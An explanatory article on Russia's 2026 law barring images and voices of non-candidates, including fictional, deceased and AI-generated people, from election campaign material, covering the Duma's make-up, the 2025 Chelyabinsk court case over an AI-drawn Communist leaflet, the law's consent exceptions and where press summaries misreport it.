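# Russia's 2026 ban on AI-generated people in election campaigning

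## Elections and campaign material in Russia

On 2 May 2026 President Vladimir Putin signed a law that bars Russian parties and candidates from using any person's image or voice in their campaign material, unless that person is a candidate or an adult citizen who agrees in writing. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, had passed it on 21 April, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026). The law is broader than the ban on people "generated by neural networks" described in press accounts such as www1.ru's *Presidential Administration Names AI as Key Challenge During State Duma Elections* (2026). Meduza's *Russian region bars Communist Party from using Lenin in campaign materials* (2026) reports that by August the Communists in the Tyumen region of Siberia had reprinted 20,000 newspapers because officials objected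 to an ordinary photograph of a Lenin monument.

### The State Duma and its parties

Voters elect the Duma's 450 members for five-year terms. Half the seats are divided among party lists in proportion to the national vote, with a 5% threshold. The other half go to the candidates who win the most votes in single-member districts. Parties that did well enough in earlier elections can nominate candidates without collecting signatures. An independent needs signatures from 3% of a district's voters, or 15,000 in a district with 500,000 voters.

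The Duma that sat until September 2026 came out of the 2021 election:

| Party | List seats | District seats | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Russia | 126 | 198 | 324 |
| Communist Party (KPRF) | 48 | 9 | 57 |
| A Just Russia | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Liberal Democratic Party (LDPR) | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| New People | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Small parties and independents | 0 | 8 | 8 |

United Russia is the party of government and supports Putin. In 2021 it took just under half of the list vote but 72% of the seats, because it did much better in the districts. The KPRF, the successor to the Soviet ruling party, is by far the largest of the other parties. The LDPR is nationalist, despite its name, and for three decades it centred on its leader, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, who died in 2022. A Just Russia leans left on welfare, and New People, founded in 2020, appeals to small business and younger city voters.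 Political scientists often call these four the "systemic opposition" because they compete for votes and attack local officials but mostly support Putin on the questions he cares about, especially the war in Ukraine.

Independent monitors do not regard Duma elections as open contests. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, an intergovernmental body that sends observers to elections, found that officials ran the 2016 Duma election more transparently than earlier ones, but that legal limits on basic rights still hampered it. It sent no mission in 2021 because Russia, citing the pandemic, capped the number of observers at a level the organisation considered too low to observe the vote properly. Freedom House, an American group that grades political rights around the world, classes Russia as "not free".

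Many of the complaints concern what happens before polling day. A law of June 2021 barred people involved in banned "extremist" organisations from standing, and within days a Moscow court declared the network of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny extremist. A law of May 2024 also barred foreign agents, people whom the state lists as being under foreign influence. Monitoring the vote has become harder too. In 2022 parliament abolished the non-voting members of local election commissions, through whom parties had followed the commissions' work. Golos, the best-known independent monitoring movement, closed in July 2025 after a court sentenced its co-chair, Grigory Melkonyants, to five years in prison.

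The 2021 vote count was also disputed. The physicist Sergei Shpilkin noticed that polling stations with implausibly high turnout also reported implausibly high shares for United Russia. He used this statistical pattern, not a recount, to estimate that the party's real share of the list vote was about a third. The KPRF had a more concrete complaint, because its candidates lost their leads in several Moscow districts once officials added the online votes.

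The authorities reject this account. The Kremlin called the 2021 vote competitive, open and honest. The Central Election Commission acknowledged some violations but treated them as local and voided the ballots concerned. The president, the lower house of parliament and the upper house each appoint a third of its members. The governor and the regional legislature each appoint half of a regional commission. These commissions matter to the image rule because they normally make the first decision on a leaflet.

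### What counts as campaign material

The rules on campaigning are in the Basic Guarantees law, mainly in Article 48. This 2002 federal law applies to every Russian election. Russia's Supreme Court (2024) instructed lower courts on campaign offences in *Об отдельных вопросах, возникающих у судов при рассмотрении дел об административных правонарушениях*. It defined campaign material as anything that shows signs of election campaigning and is meant for mass distribution during a campaign. Campaigning is activity that prompts voters, or aims to prompt them, to vote for or against a candidate or list.

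Russian election officials count a wide range of material as campaigning. *Модуль 10. Информирование избирателей. Предвыборная агитация*, a lecture from RCOIT, the centre that trains them, lists calls to vote, statements of preference, predictions of what will happen if someone wins, information that dwells on one candidate with approving or disapproving comment, and news of what a candidate does outside work. The final item is any activity that helps to create a positive or negative attitude to a candidate or party, which could cover almost anything a party prints about itself. For example, a short report on a monument the party paid for contains no call to vote, but it plausibly makes readers think better of the party.

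Parties must have all their campaign material made inside Russia. A printing firm or sole trader can take the work only after publishing its prices and filing them with the election commission, no later than 30 days after the election is officially announced. It must offer every party and candidate equal terms. Foreign agents may not do the work. Ordinary citizens can campaign in ways that cost nothing, by talking to neighbours or handing out leaflets that a candidate has paid for, but a supporter who pays for leaflets privately commits an offence.

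Candidates and parties must pay the makers of campaign material in advance from their election fund, a dedicated pool for campaign spending. Each printed or audiovisual item carries an imprint with the names of the maker and the client, the date, the number of copies and a statement that it was paid for from the fund.

Before distributing an item, the party or candidate must give the election commission a copy, the addresses of whoever made and ordered it, and proof of payment. For federal and regional elections, they must also provide a machine-readable electronic version. Since 2022, parties have had to file material for broadcasters and newspapers in the same way, noting which candidates' images appear in it. The commission's approval isn't required, but a commission that enforces the rule receives every lawful leaflet before voters see it and can object at once.

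The client, maker and distributor of material that breaks the rules can all be liable under the code of administrative offences, as can the owner of a website or messaging channel that carries it. The Supreme Court exempted postmen who deliver unlawful leaflets on an employer's orders; the employer is liable instead.

### The image rule before 2026

Russia restricted the use of people's pictures in campaign material before AI became a concern. Until 2016, Article 48 let a party print a picture of anyone who gave written consent. It required no consent for pictures of candidates, including those showing them with their spouses, children and parents. In April 2016, parliament removed the consent option. Under the new paragraph 9.1, a party could show only the candidates it had nominated, and candidates could show only themselves. In both cases, the candidates could appear among an unspecified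 group of people, such as a crowd at a rally.

Under these rules, a party could quote a local teacher's praise for its candidate if she consented in writing, but it could not print her photograph. A separate paragraph bars images of anyone under 18, so candidates could not use pictures of themselves as children. The consent exception of 2026 restores part of what parliament had removed ten years earlier.

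The early disputes, in 2016, were about drawings, as the word "deepfake" only came into use late the following year. The Moscow Times' *Opposition Campaign Leaflets Banned for Putin Cartoon* (2016) describes two of them. In Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, the regional commission banned a Communist candidate's hand-drawn picture of Stalin, then relented after the Central Election Commission said that the restriction did not cover dead people or hand-drawn images. To test this, Nikolai Lyaskin, a Moscow candidate for the opposition party PARNAS, printed leaflets with cartoons of Putin, two senior ministers and the businessman Arkady Rotenberg. His district commission told him to withdraw them, so it was not applying the exemption for drawings, at least to pictures of living people.

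By June 2024, the Supreme Court had ruled out the looser reading, telling lower courts that paragraph 9.1 covered images of any natural person, living or dead, in photographs, video, works of art or pictures made with computer technology. Meduza, drawing on the business daily Kommersant, dates the ban on images of dead people to May 2026. That is probably right for the text of the statute, but the court had already interpreted the older rule to include them two years before.

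The court did not mention people who never existed. "Natural person" is a legal term for a human being with rights and duties, and a made-up face arguably does not belong to one. Russian judges first had to decide this question in 2025, in a case about an AI-drawn Communist leaflet from the Chelyabinsk region.

### Invented people and copies of real ones

Russian law defines artificial intelligence, but the definition describes a technology and does not help much in deciding whether a picture shows a person, or which person. Ilinyh (2026), in *Election Campaigning and Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a 2019 national strategy, which describes AI as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions and gets results comparable to, or better than, those of human intellectual work. A federal law of 26 July 2026 on large AI models uses much the same definition, according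 to *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) by AEB, an association of European companies in Russia.

An AI-generated image is a picture or video that a machine-learning model produces, often from a typed description. An AI-generated voice is speech produced by such a model, and it may be generic or based on recordings of a particular speaker. Neither has to resemble a real person. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, video or recording that makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not.

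Strictly defined, a deepfake depicts a real person, but many people use the word more loosely. The American law firm Wiley, in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), applies it to realistic AI images and videos of people in general. The legal scholar Vladimir Nikishin (2026), in *Регулирование генеративного ИИ в целях противодействия распространению фейковой информации за рубежом*, argues that the lack of a common definition makes effective rules harder to write. *Памфилова оценила ролик с "голосующим" на выборах в Госдуму Канье Уэстом* (Olga Ananyeva, 2026) reports that Ella Pamfilova, who heads the Central Election Commission, showed an AI-made clip at a briefing during the September 2026 vote. In it, the American rapper Kanye West, an alien and a pensioner with a hippopotamus came to the polls. Pamfilova called such deepfakes a danger. Under the stricter definition, the depiction of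 West is a deepfake, but the depiction of the pensioner is not if she isn't based on a real person.

Fake recordings of real people and images of invented people can do different kinds of harm. A false recording of a politician can mislead voters about what that politician said, and it wrongs the person copied. An invented family on a leaflet wrongs no real person in this way. It may still mislead readers who take the family for real supporters, though advertisers did the same with paid models long before AI. Consent also differs, because only a living person can sign a form.

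AI-generated likenesses of dead people are a difficult case. The LDPR has campaigned with a synthesised voice of Zhirinovsky, who died in 2022. www1.ru's *Neuro-Zhirinovsky will not be allowed to campaign in elections* (2026), published while the bill was still before the Duma, named the voice as one of the bill's targets. The voice meets the definition of a deepfake because it copies a real man and has him say things he never said, and he cannot consent to its use. But voters who know he is dead are unlikely to mistake it for a recent recording.

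Legislators elsewhere have treated invented people and real people's likenesses separately. Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025) explains that New York requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated "synthetic performers", while a different statute requires prior consent for the commercial use of a dead person's likeness. The disclosure rule applies to commercial advertising, not elections. By 2024, Russia's Basic Guarantees law already prohibited passing off misleading images and recordings as authentic, including computer-made ones, in a separate article from the one on who may appear in campaign material. A convincing deepfake of a rival was therefore unlawful before the 2026 law.

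It can be hard to classify a particular picture. Ilinyh points out that a generator may use photographs of people without their knowledge and produce an image that resembles them. A party could then order an image of an invented person in good faith and print one that looks like someone who lives in the district.

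## The 2025 court case over an AI-drawn Communist leaflet

For the 2025 regional elections, the KPRF's branch in Chelyabinsk, an industrial region in the Urals, signed a contract for a leaflet made with a neural network. The leaflet showed people drawn in the style of a Soviet poster. All 60 seats in the regional legislature were at stake, according to Wikipedia's *2025 Chelyabinsk Oblast legislative election*, and voting ran from 12 to 14 September.

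Ilinyh notes that the dispute over this leaflet was Russia's first court case about AI in campaign material, although campaigns had used AI before. In the same round of elections, a video showed Oleg Nikolaev, the governor of Chuvashia, and his team walking out to music in front of unnaturally large animals. Ilinyh mentions the video as an example of material that draws no complaints.

### The commission and the two courts

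The regional election commission declared the leaflet unlawful on 22 August. It relied on paragraph 9.1 of Article 48, which then allowed a party to show its own candidates and almost nobody else, and paragraph 6, which bans images of minors. Some of the figures presumably looked younger than 18, since the commission could judge an invented person's age only by appearance.

The party challenged the decision and won. On 10 September, two days before voting began, the Chelyabinsk Regional Court held that the commission had acted unlawfully. It gave four reasons:

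- Only a specific natural person, with a set of personal data, can take part in electoral relations.
- The law bans images only of people who really exist, and this goes for minors too.
- The figures on the leaflet do not correspond to images of natural persons.
- The party's representatives had proved that they wanted abstract, algorithm-generated figures and had not used photographs or other images of particular people.

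If the court was right that the ban covers only people who exist, that settles the case. The point about personal data goes too far, because dead people take no part in elections either, and the Supreme Court had told judges a year earlier that paragraph 9.1 covers them. To be consistent, the regional court would have had to say that the rule covers people who exist or once existed. The evidence about how the party ordered the picture helps show that nobody posed for it, but it can't rule out an accidental likeness.

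The regional prosecutor's office also supported the party's reading, though it had no obvious reason to favour a Communist leaflet. Prosecutors give the court an opinion in Russian election cases, but the judge doesn't have to follow it.

The victory was probably of little practical use, because Russian judgments normally take effect only after the appeal deadline has passed, and the election was days away. On 8 October, more than three weeks after the vote, the Second Court of Appeal of General Jurisdiction overturned the judgment and restored the commission's decision.

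The appeal judges started from the purpose of paragraph 9.1, relying on the Constitutional Court's interpretation that campaigning must not give voters a distorted idea of a candidate or manipulate them. Ilinyh summarises this interpretation without identifying the ruling it comes from. The judges then found that the leaflet did contain images of people, whom they described as "attractive people in a style close to many voters". None of these people was a KPRF candidate, so the leaflet broke the law.

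At least in Ilinyh's summary, this reasoning is incomplete. The Constitutional Court's principle explains why parliament might want to restrict pictures in campaign material, but it doesn't settle whether a figure that depicts nobody is a natural person. It's also unclear whose image the leaflet distorted. A flattering drawing of anonymous people may make a party look popular or wholesome, as much lawful campaigning does, but it gives no false information about any particular candidate.

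Ilinyh argues that the appeal court should have applied the statute as written instead of reading it broadly, and that the two courts' opposite rulings left the law unclear. The article was published in March 2026, a few weeks before parliament rewrote the rule. It mentions no further appeal, though Ilinyh expected that the Supreme Court or even the Constitutional Court would have to settle the question.

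### What counts as an image of a person

The phrase "image of a natural person" can mean an image of a particular person or any image with a person in it. The regional court read it the first way and the appeal court the second.

The rules on images in Russian civil law generally concern a particular person. The Supreme Court of Russia's *О применении судами некоторых положений раздела I части первой Гражданского кодекса* (2015) explains what it means to publish a "citizen's image", and its examples include citizens who post their own pictures online. Ekaterina Khodyreva (2025), in *Право на изображение гражданина*, classes the right to one's image as a personal right. Such a right must belong to someone, and nobody holds it for the image of an invented steelworker.

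A closer comparison is with election law, where the Supreme Court explained in its 2024 resolution on campaign offences that referendum material may show a natural person only if that person consents in writing and the campaign gives the commission proof. A natural person in this rule is evidently someone who can sign a form. If the phrase also covered invented figures, no referendum leaflet could include a drawing of an imaginary voter, because nobody could consent on the figure's behalf, and it would be strange if parliament had intended that.

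Election officials had also treated drawings as pictures of particular people. In 2011, when campaign material could show people only with their permission, the commission in Nizhny Novgorod banned Communist leaflets that caricatured Putin. The Moscow Times' *Putin Caricatures Banned Over Privacy* (2011) reports that the drawings never named him, but that commission officials and even the party's representatives agreed it was "100 percent" him. The commission's deputy head said that the restriction applied to images of real people. If the test was whether viewers could recognise a real person, the Chelyabinsk figures would have passed, because they didn't depict anyone recognisable.

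The wording of paragraph 9.1 partly supports the appeal court, however. Parliament would hardly have needed an exception for candidates shown in a crowd if the ban applied only to people whom voters could recognise, since most faces in a crowd are strangers. So the party could not safely rely on the argument that nobody could identify the figures in the leaflet. It needed the stronger argument that the people shown did not exist. The crowd exception doesn't affect that argument, because the people in a photographed crowd are real even if nobody knows their names.

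The Supreme Court's description of the ban also sounds broad, but its list of works of art and computer-made pictures only covers how a picture is made. A computer can produce a portrait of Putin as easily as one of an imaginary worker. A judge could take the list to include people who never lived, since artists often paint them, but the only category of people the court singled out was the dead.

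On the wording alone, then, the regional court had the better case. The purpose of the rule is harder to pin down.

One possible purpose of the rule is to protect people from having their faces used without permission. That would fit the regional court's reading, but it can't explain why the version of paragraph 9.1 in force in 2025 barred a supporter's photograph even if she wanted to appear.

Parliament may instead have wanted to stop parties from using the reputations of people who were not running. This would explain bans on pictures of Putin and Stalin, and it would also support the KPRF's case, since an invented worker has no reputation to use. But it would not explain why the paragraph also barred a photograph of a paid model unknown to voters.

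The ban on unknown models suggests a broader purpose: to make parties campaign with their own candidates and keep other appealing faces off their leaflets. This is a better argument for the appeal court's result than the court's remarks about attractiveness, and the best one available. A voter who sees a stranger on a leaflet usually can't tell whether the stranger exists. If the law bans a photograph of a smiling nurse but allows a realistic AI-generated nurse, a party can get much the same effect by switching to a generator. Commissions would also have to investigate how each picture was made. The KPRF could show its contract and explain its intentions, but commissions would struggle to check such an account for every leaflet in the weeks before a vote.

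This argument is weaker for the disputed leaflet, because a drawing in Soviet poster style is much less likely than a realistic photograph to be mistaken for a picture of real supporters. If the objection was to the style, a poster of a factory and a red flag could have stirred the same nostalgia, and paragraph 9.1 would not have applied because the poster showed no people. The appeal court's reading also needs a limit. If a drawn figure counts as a natural person whether or not anyone sat for it, someone has to decide whether silhouettes and the figures on road signs count too.

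The ban on images of minors raises the same problem. The Supreme Court treats it as part of a wider prohibition on involving under-18s in campaigning, for example by having them call for votes, hand out leaflets or help make campaign material. An invented child does none of these things. But the court also applies the image ban to childhood pictures of adult candidates, where no child takes part either, so the ban can't be only about protecting children from political work. This slightly strengthens the commission's case.

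The appeal court's ruling is defensible as policy, but it stretches the wording of the statute. Printing a forbidden image is an administrative offence, so a party should be able to tell from the statute what it may print.

### The Supreme Court's rule on computer-made fakes

The commission could not easily have avoided these difficulties by treating the leaflet as a fake. Point 20 of the Supreme Court's resolution No. 17 of 25 June 2024 lists the kinds of campaign material that can lead to a penalty under Article 5.12 of the code of administrative offences. One entry enforces the existing rule in Article 56 of the Basic Guarantees law against passing off misleading images and recordings as authentic.

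The Chelyabinsk leaflet did not break this rule, because the KPRF said from the start that a neural network had made it. Ilinyh concludes that the authorities could not penalise the party even if a court found the leaflet unlawful.

That conclusion is right for the rule on fakes but probably too broad, because a separate entry in point 20 covers images that break paragraph 9.1 and doesn't require deception. Once the appeal court had decided that the figures were natural persons, openly stating that AI drew them was no defence under this entry. A better defence would have been that the party was not at fault. The Supreme Court tells judges to establish fault before imposing a penalty, and it would be hard to blame a party for misreading a rule that a regional court and a prosecutor had read the same way.

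*Искусственный интеллект на выборах* (Ivan Navagin, 2025), a short conference paper on AI and voting rights, cites resolution No. 17 for the rule against images passed off as authentic. It doesn't mention the entry on natural persons, which mattered more in the Chelyabinsk case. The paper illustrates how easy it was, before the case, to see computer-made campaign images mainly as a problem of authenticity.

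### The gap in the law

The Basic Guarantees law had no provision on AI in campaign material. Its rules on pictures of people and on fakes did not clearly cover an openly artificial picture that showed no real person.

Ilinyh suggests that the courts would have treated the leaflet as a plain breach of Article 48 if a neural network had not made it. This is true of a photograph of models, who are real people, but doubtful for a painting of imaginary workers, which would have raised the same question. The gap had therefore existed for as long as paragraph 9.1. AI made it more important in practice, because a party that could not print photographs of its supporters could now order realistic substitutes cheaply, without asking anyone to pose.

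The appeal ruling closed the legal gap for this leaflet but did not formally bind courts in other cases, so the next party to print images of invented people could have made the same argument. A bill to permit labelled AI images was already before the State Duma, but it covered only Duma elections and would not have helped a regional branch. The law of May 2026 instead extended the ban to people who never existed.

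## What the 2026 law forbids and allows

The image rule was a small part of bill No. 1155581-8, a long package of election amendments. Deputies from four of the Duma's five factions, all but the KPRF, submitted the package on 19 February 2026, according to *La Russia tra processo elettorale, attività parlamentare e controllo digitale* (Galimova, 2026). The sponsors included deputies from the LDPR, although the rule would remove the party's founder from its leaflets.

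The Duma passed the bill on 21 April and the Federation Council, the upper house, approved it on 29 April. Putin signed it on 2 May, four and a half months before the Duma election of 18–20 September.

The February version may have been stricter than the final one. Galimova describes it as a ban on digitally created images of real, invented or dead people, with one exception for candidates' official photographs. When a Duma committee approved the package, the headline in the business magazine Profile's *Комитет Думы одобрил запрет на ИИ-образы людей в предвыборной агитации* (2026) also mentioned an exception only for candidates. Reports of the April vote mention another exception, for people who give written consent. Either deputies added it before the April vote or the early summaries left it out. The first seems slightly more likely, because the exception is hard to overlook.

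Regions have their own election laws, which must follow the federal rules. On 17 June the legislature of Irkutsk, a region in eastern Siberia, took up a bill that sets out the new rule in full, *О проекте закона Иркутской области № ПЗ-1666* (2026). The bill adds the rule, in almost identical words, to two regional laws, on elections to the regional legislature and on municipal elections. It also provides for electronic vote protocols and for publishing campaign accounts online, both of which Galimova lists among the other parts of the federal package. The drafters evidently worked from the federal law, but they were adapting it for the region, so the federal wording may differ in places.

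### The ban and its exceptions

The rule takes up two paragraphs. The first replaces the text of the old paragraph 9.1 and lists the only cases in which campaign material may use a natural person's image or voice:

- A party may use the image and voice of any candidate it has nominated, including those on its list, and may show them among an unspecified group of people.
- A candidate may use their own image and voice, and may also appear among an unspecified group.
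- Anyone else may appear if they are a Russian citizen aged 18 or over, agree in writing and are under none of the legal restrictions that the paragraph lists.

The second paragraph, which is new, bans using the image or voice of a human being, "including fictional or deceased", outside those three cases. The ban expressly covers images and sound recordings made with information technology.

The courts had disagreed about whether a drawn worker in the Chelyabinsk leaflet was a "natural person". The new ban settles the question by using *chelovek*, the everyday Russian word for a human being, and adding that the human may be fictional. A party can no longer argue that the ban doesn't cover its figures because they never existed. The consent exception doesn't allow them either, because it still requires a citizen who can sign.

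The drafters also put a second noun, *obraz*, in brackets after "image". It can mean a likeness, a figure or a character. They probably wanted to cover depictions that a party might claim are not images of anybody. A possible example is an actor made up as Stalin. He could consent to the use of his own face, but the leaflet would still depict a dead man. Galimova expects the rule to cover silhouettes of Zhirinovsky as well as photographs of him.

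The law sets no minimum for what either noun covers. A picture of a hand dropping a ballot into a box shows part of a human being, and the walking figure on a pedestrian crossing sign in a sense depicts one too. Banning either would be absurd, but the wording gives an election commission no test for exempting them.

The law mentions information technology only as an example, so the ban covers both an oil painting of an imaginary steelworker and an AI-generated one. The term also includes photo editing and ordinary computer animation. This makes the commission's job easier, because it no longer has to work out how a picture was made.

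The old paragraph dealt only with images, so the rule on voices is new. The Irkutsk bill also inserts the word "voice" in several other places where the law had mentioned only pictures, including the notice that parties give the commission about who appears in their broadcasts.

This also affects radio advertisements that have little to do with deepfakes. A party that plays a genuine recording of a rival's speech is using a voice it has no right to use. A professional narrator is also a natural person, so on a literal reading she has to sign a consent form too. Replacing her with the synthetic voice of an invented person makes things worse, because the ban covers that voice and there is nobody to give consent. The party would have a better argument if the software copied the voice of a real speaker who had agreed to it. These conclusions are inferred from the law's general wording, which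 has no special rule for narrators.

Under the exceptions for candidates, a party may use images of any of its own candidates, but a candidate may use only their own image. A candidate in a single-member district therefore seems to need the party leader's signed consent for a leaflet showing the two of them together, while the party could print the same picture without it. The exception for an unspecified group of people applies only if a candidate is also in the picture. As worded, the law would require signed consent from everyone in a photograph of a rally with no candidate in it, even if it showed several hundred people.

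### Who can give consent

The Irkutsk bill identifies the restrictions on consent only by their numbers in the Basic Guarantees law: paragraph 6 of Article 3 and paragraphs 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.6 of Article 4. In outline, they exclude the following citizens:

- foreign agents
- people whom a court has declared legally incapable, and prisoners serving a sentence
- people who also hold another country's citizenship or the right to live there permanently
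- people with certain convictions, including for serious and extremist crimes, in some cases for years after the sentence ends
- people involved in organisations that a court has banned as extremist or terrorist

Parliament wrote most of these restrictions to decide who may stand for office, and only the one on incapacity and prison takes away the right to vote. The consent exception applies all of them to people who only want to appear on someone else's leaflet. A Russian with a second passport can vote and tell her neighbours whom to vote for, but a party can't print her photograph on a leaflet even if she consents.

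The list also differs from the list of people who may not campaign at all. *Выборы в Госдуму — 2026* (2026), a guide from parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, lists state officials, voting members of election commissions, journalists at work and members of religious associations during services among those barred from campaigning. Their occupations don't prevent any of them from consenting to the use of their picture. Under the image rule alone, United Russia could therefore print a photograph of Putin if he signed the form, whereas the 2016 rule allowed this only if he was the party's candidate. A commission might still object that an official who lets a leaflet use his picture is campaigning, and the wording of the image rule doesn't resolve that objection.

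Parlamentskaya Gazeta explains that, under a separate rule on quotations, a party may not use a person's statement about a party or candidate if that person has no right to campaign. If the person does have that right, the party must file their written consent with the material. A leaflet with a teacher's photograph and her praise for the candidate therefore seems to need her consent for the picture and separate consent for the words.

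### The consent form and the foreign-agent notice

Under the Irkutsk bill, the party or candidate must file a document confirming that the supporter agrees and is not subject to any of the listed restrictions. The document must follow a form set by the Central Election Commission, so a signed letter from the supporter is not enough. The party or candidate files it with the relevant election commission, along with the copy of the material they already have to submit. For television and radio material, they file it with the recording and the details of whose image or voice the recording contains.

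The second confirmation will probably cause more trouble. A party can easily find out whether a supporter is willing, but it may have no good way to check for an old conviction or a foreign residence permit. The bill has no rule for a supporter who gives a false answer, changes their mind after the leaflets are out, or signs in July and becomes a foreign agent in August. A cautious party would ask a few well-known people whose backgrounds are easy to check, and avoid group photographs.

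People who are affiliated with a foreign agent, but are not foreign agents themselves, can appear in campaign material. Affiliation broadly means that they have worked for a foreign agent, belonged to one or received money from one. Any material that uses such a person's image or voice must carry a notice of the affiliation. This requirement covers every natural person, including candidates and supporters who sign a form. The new image rule requires no other notice, so a party that prints an AI-generated portrait of its candidate does not have to label it as AI. Labelling an image of an invented person does not make it lawful.

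### Penalties

The Irkutsk bill creates no new penalty. It adds the general ban, the foreign-agent notice and the consent document to existing lists of requirements for campaign material. A leaflet can therefore break the law if its picture is unlawful, or if the picture is lawful but the party failed to file the form.

The penalties under Article 5.12 of the code of administrative offences still apply to images that break paragraph 9.1. The new general ban has its own paragraph, which the Supreme Court's 2024 guidance doesn't mention because it predates the ban, but a court would probably treat violations of the two paragraphs the same way.

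The KPRF could plausibly have denied fault in Chelyabinsk, but that defence is now weaker, because a party that prints an invented family after May 2026 can hardly claim to have misunderstood the word "fictional". The defence is still plausible in borderline cases, such as a silhouette or a generated face that turns out to resemble a real person.

The fine may matter less to a party in the middle of a campaign than the lost print run, because the party has already paid the printer by the time a commission objects.

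### Where press summaries differ from the text

Press summaries mostly describe the law as one about AI. Business Magazine reported that a new rule requires written consent when campaigns use AI to create a citizen's image or voice. Profile's headline referred to a ban on "AI images of people". According to www1.ru, the law prohibits neural-network images and voices of real, fictional and dead people "without their written consent", with an exception only for candidates.

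The www1.ru sentence cannot be right, because fictional and dead people do not give written consent. It also omits living supporters, the only people for whom the consent exception was written. Business Magazine includes them but mistakenly reports that candidates may use their own digital likeness in material for a broad audience with no specific target group. It seems to have misread the clause about an "unspecified group of people", which concerns who may appear around the candidate in the picture, not who sees it.

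The most important error in these summaries is that they limit the ban to AI-generated images. A campaign manager who relied on them would think that an ordinary photograph of a paid model, or of Lenin, was safe to use. Galimova's account also describes a proposal aimed at artificially generated images, but then explains that the LDPR could no longer use photographs of Zhirinovsky.

The consent requirement relaxes the 2016 rule for ordinary photographs of living supporters. The summaries are also misleading on this point, because they make consent sound like a new burden on campaigns.

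| Material | Before May 2026 | Under the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of a consenting adult supporter | Unlawful | Lawful with the form |
| Photograph of a dead person | Unlawful, on the Supreme Court's reading | Unlawful in the text itself |
| Drawing of an invented person | Disputed in court | Unlawful |
| Genuine recording of a rival's voice | Outside the image rule | Unlawful without the rival's consent |

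Only the third row has much to do with AI, and even there the ban would also cover a pencil drawing. The journalists mistook one example of what the ban covers for the whole ban. They were not simply careless, since AI was the new element in the debate and the text does mention information technology.

### Seven cases

The wording gives a direct answer in six of these seven cases, at least in their simplest form.

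| Case | Result | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A candidate's AI-generated portrait | Lawful for the candidate and the party that nominated them | Stated |
| An invented family | Unlawful | Stated |
| A photograph of Lenin | Unlawful | Stated |
| A singer who consents | Lawful for an adult citizen under no listed restriction, with the form | Stated |
| A deepfake of a rival | Unlawful | Stated, though without the word "deepfake" |
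| A child | Unlawful | Stated |
| A talking animal | Picture probably lawful, voice unclear | Inferred |

**A candidate's AI-generated portrait.** The exceptions for candidates don't depend on how the picture was made, and Business Magazine reports this part of the law correctly. The law sets no standard for how closely the portrait must resemble the candidate. If a generator made him slimmer or put him in a flooded village he never visited, he would still be using his own image, so any objection would have to come under the older ban on passing off misleading pictures as authentic. If the generator showed him as a ten-year-old, the ban on images of minors would probably apply, as it does to real childhood pictures.

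It is less clear whether the law allows an AI-generated crowd behind a candidate. Parliament presumably had photographs of rallies in mind when it allowed an unspecified group of people. But the new ban on fictional humans does not apply to anything the first paragraph permits, and that paragraph does not require the crowd to be real. A party could reasonably argue that an AI-generated crowd is lawful as long as its candidate is standing in it.

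**An invented family** is close to what the Chelyabinsk party printed, and the word "fictional" now covers it. Adding a candidate to the picture probably wouldn't make it lawful, because two parents and their children around a kitchen table are a small and quite definite group. The children also raise the separate problem of minors. The party could lawfully photograph a real couple, without their children, and file two forms.

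**A photograph of Lenin.** A portrait taken during Lenin's lifetime is plainly the image of a dead person. Meduza reported that officials in the Tyumen region inferred in August that a photograph of his statue is too. The word *obraz* supports their reading, because a monument is a likeness. But the photograph was of a town monument, and many Russian town squares have one. If the officials were right, a candidate photographed in front of the town hall may have to crop out a statue of Lenin.

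The rule covers only images and voices, so a party can still write about Lenin by name. The rule also doesn't stop it from putting a red flag next to the text.

A singer who consents can appear in a campaign video, perform a song for it, or both. As the bill is worded, the campaign could also use an AI-generated version of her, because the consent exception lifts the ban on images and recordings made with information technology. The bill does not require her to agree to AI specifically, so a singer who expected the party to use a photograph might find that it used AI instead. Anyone who sings with her needs a consent form too. A campaign cannot use a Soviet recording by a singer who has since died, even if the heirs agree, because the exception requires consent from the person whose voice it is. A foreign singer cannot take part at all.

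A party can't lawfully use a deepfake of a rival, because the rival isn't its own candidate and, in practice, won't sign a consent form. The commission doesn't have to prove that the picture is fake. The drawback is that the law also bans an accurate photograph of the rival, or a true recording of a promise he later broke. The party can still describe the promise in print, subject to the other rules on campaigning, but it can't play the recording to voters.

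The consent exception applies only to people aged 18 or over, and the law has no provision for a parent to consent on a child's behalf. Parlamentskaya Gazeta notes that election law bans minors' images and statements from campaign material. The general ban on fictional people also covers invented children, so it no longer matters whether a fictional figure can count as a minor.

A picture of a talking animal should be lawful, because an animal is not a human being. The giant animals in the 2025 video from Chuvashia would be allowed, although any members of the governor's team who walked beside them would now need to be candidates or to sign. Characters from folklore are less certain, and Galimova counts them among the images that the KPRF stands to lose. A knight from a Russian epic is obviously an invented human, but a bear that dresses and behaves like a person is harder to classify.

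The law is harder to apply if the bear speaks. If an actor supplies the voice, the recording reproduces a real person's voice, and the actor can sign the form. If a machine generates the voice, the party can argue that it belongs to a bear, while the commission can argue that voters hear a human being who does not exist. The law's wording supports either view. A cautious party would hire an adult citizen as the voice actor and file the form, or use subtitles instead of speech.

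## The arguments for the ban and the objection that it weakens some parties

According to Galimova, the official reason for the image rule is to stop campaigns from manipulating voters and spreading content that alters how the public sees the candidates. Business Magazine gives a second aim, making campaigns more transparent. Neither aim obviously requires banning photographs of Lenin, so supporters have to show that such a broad rule works better than one limited to fakes.

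### The case for a flat rule

Voters are choosing who will sit in parliament, so a leaflet should help them judge the candidates. They cannot learn how a candidate would vote on pensions from a picture of a dead leader or a cheerful invented family. The Constitutional Court's principle that campaigning must not distort voters' idea of a candidate supports this view. If the purpose of the ban is to keep attention on the candidates, it hardly matters whether the picture deceives anyone.

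The consent exception fits badly with this argument. A party can now use the popularity of any living singer who consents in writing, which the 2016 rule did not allow. It can also show every candidate on its list, including those who do not intend to serve. Russians call such candidates "locomotives" because they pull the list along. In 2021 United Russia put Sergei Shoigu and Sergei Lavrov, then the defence and foreign ministers, among the top five names on its list, and both declined their seats after the vote. The 2026 rule would still allow the party to show their faces.

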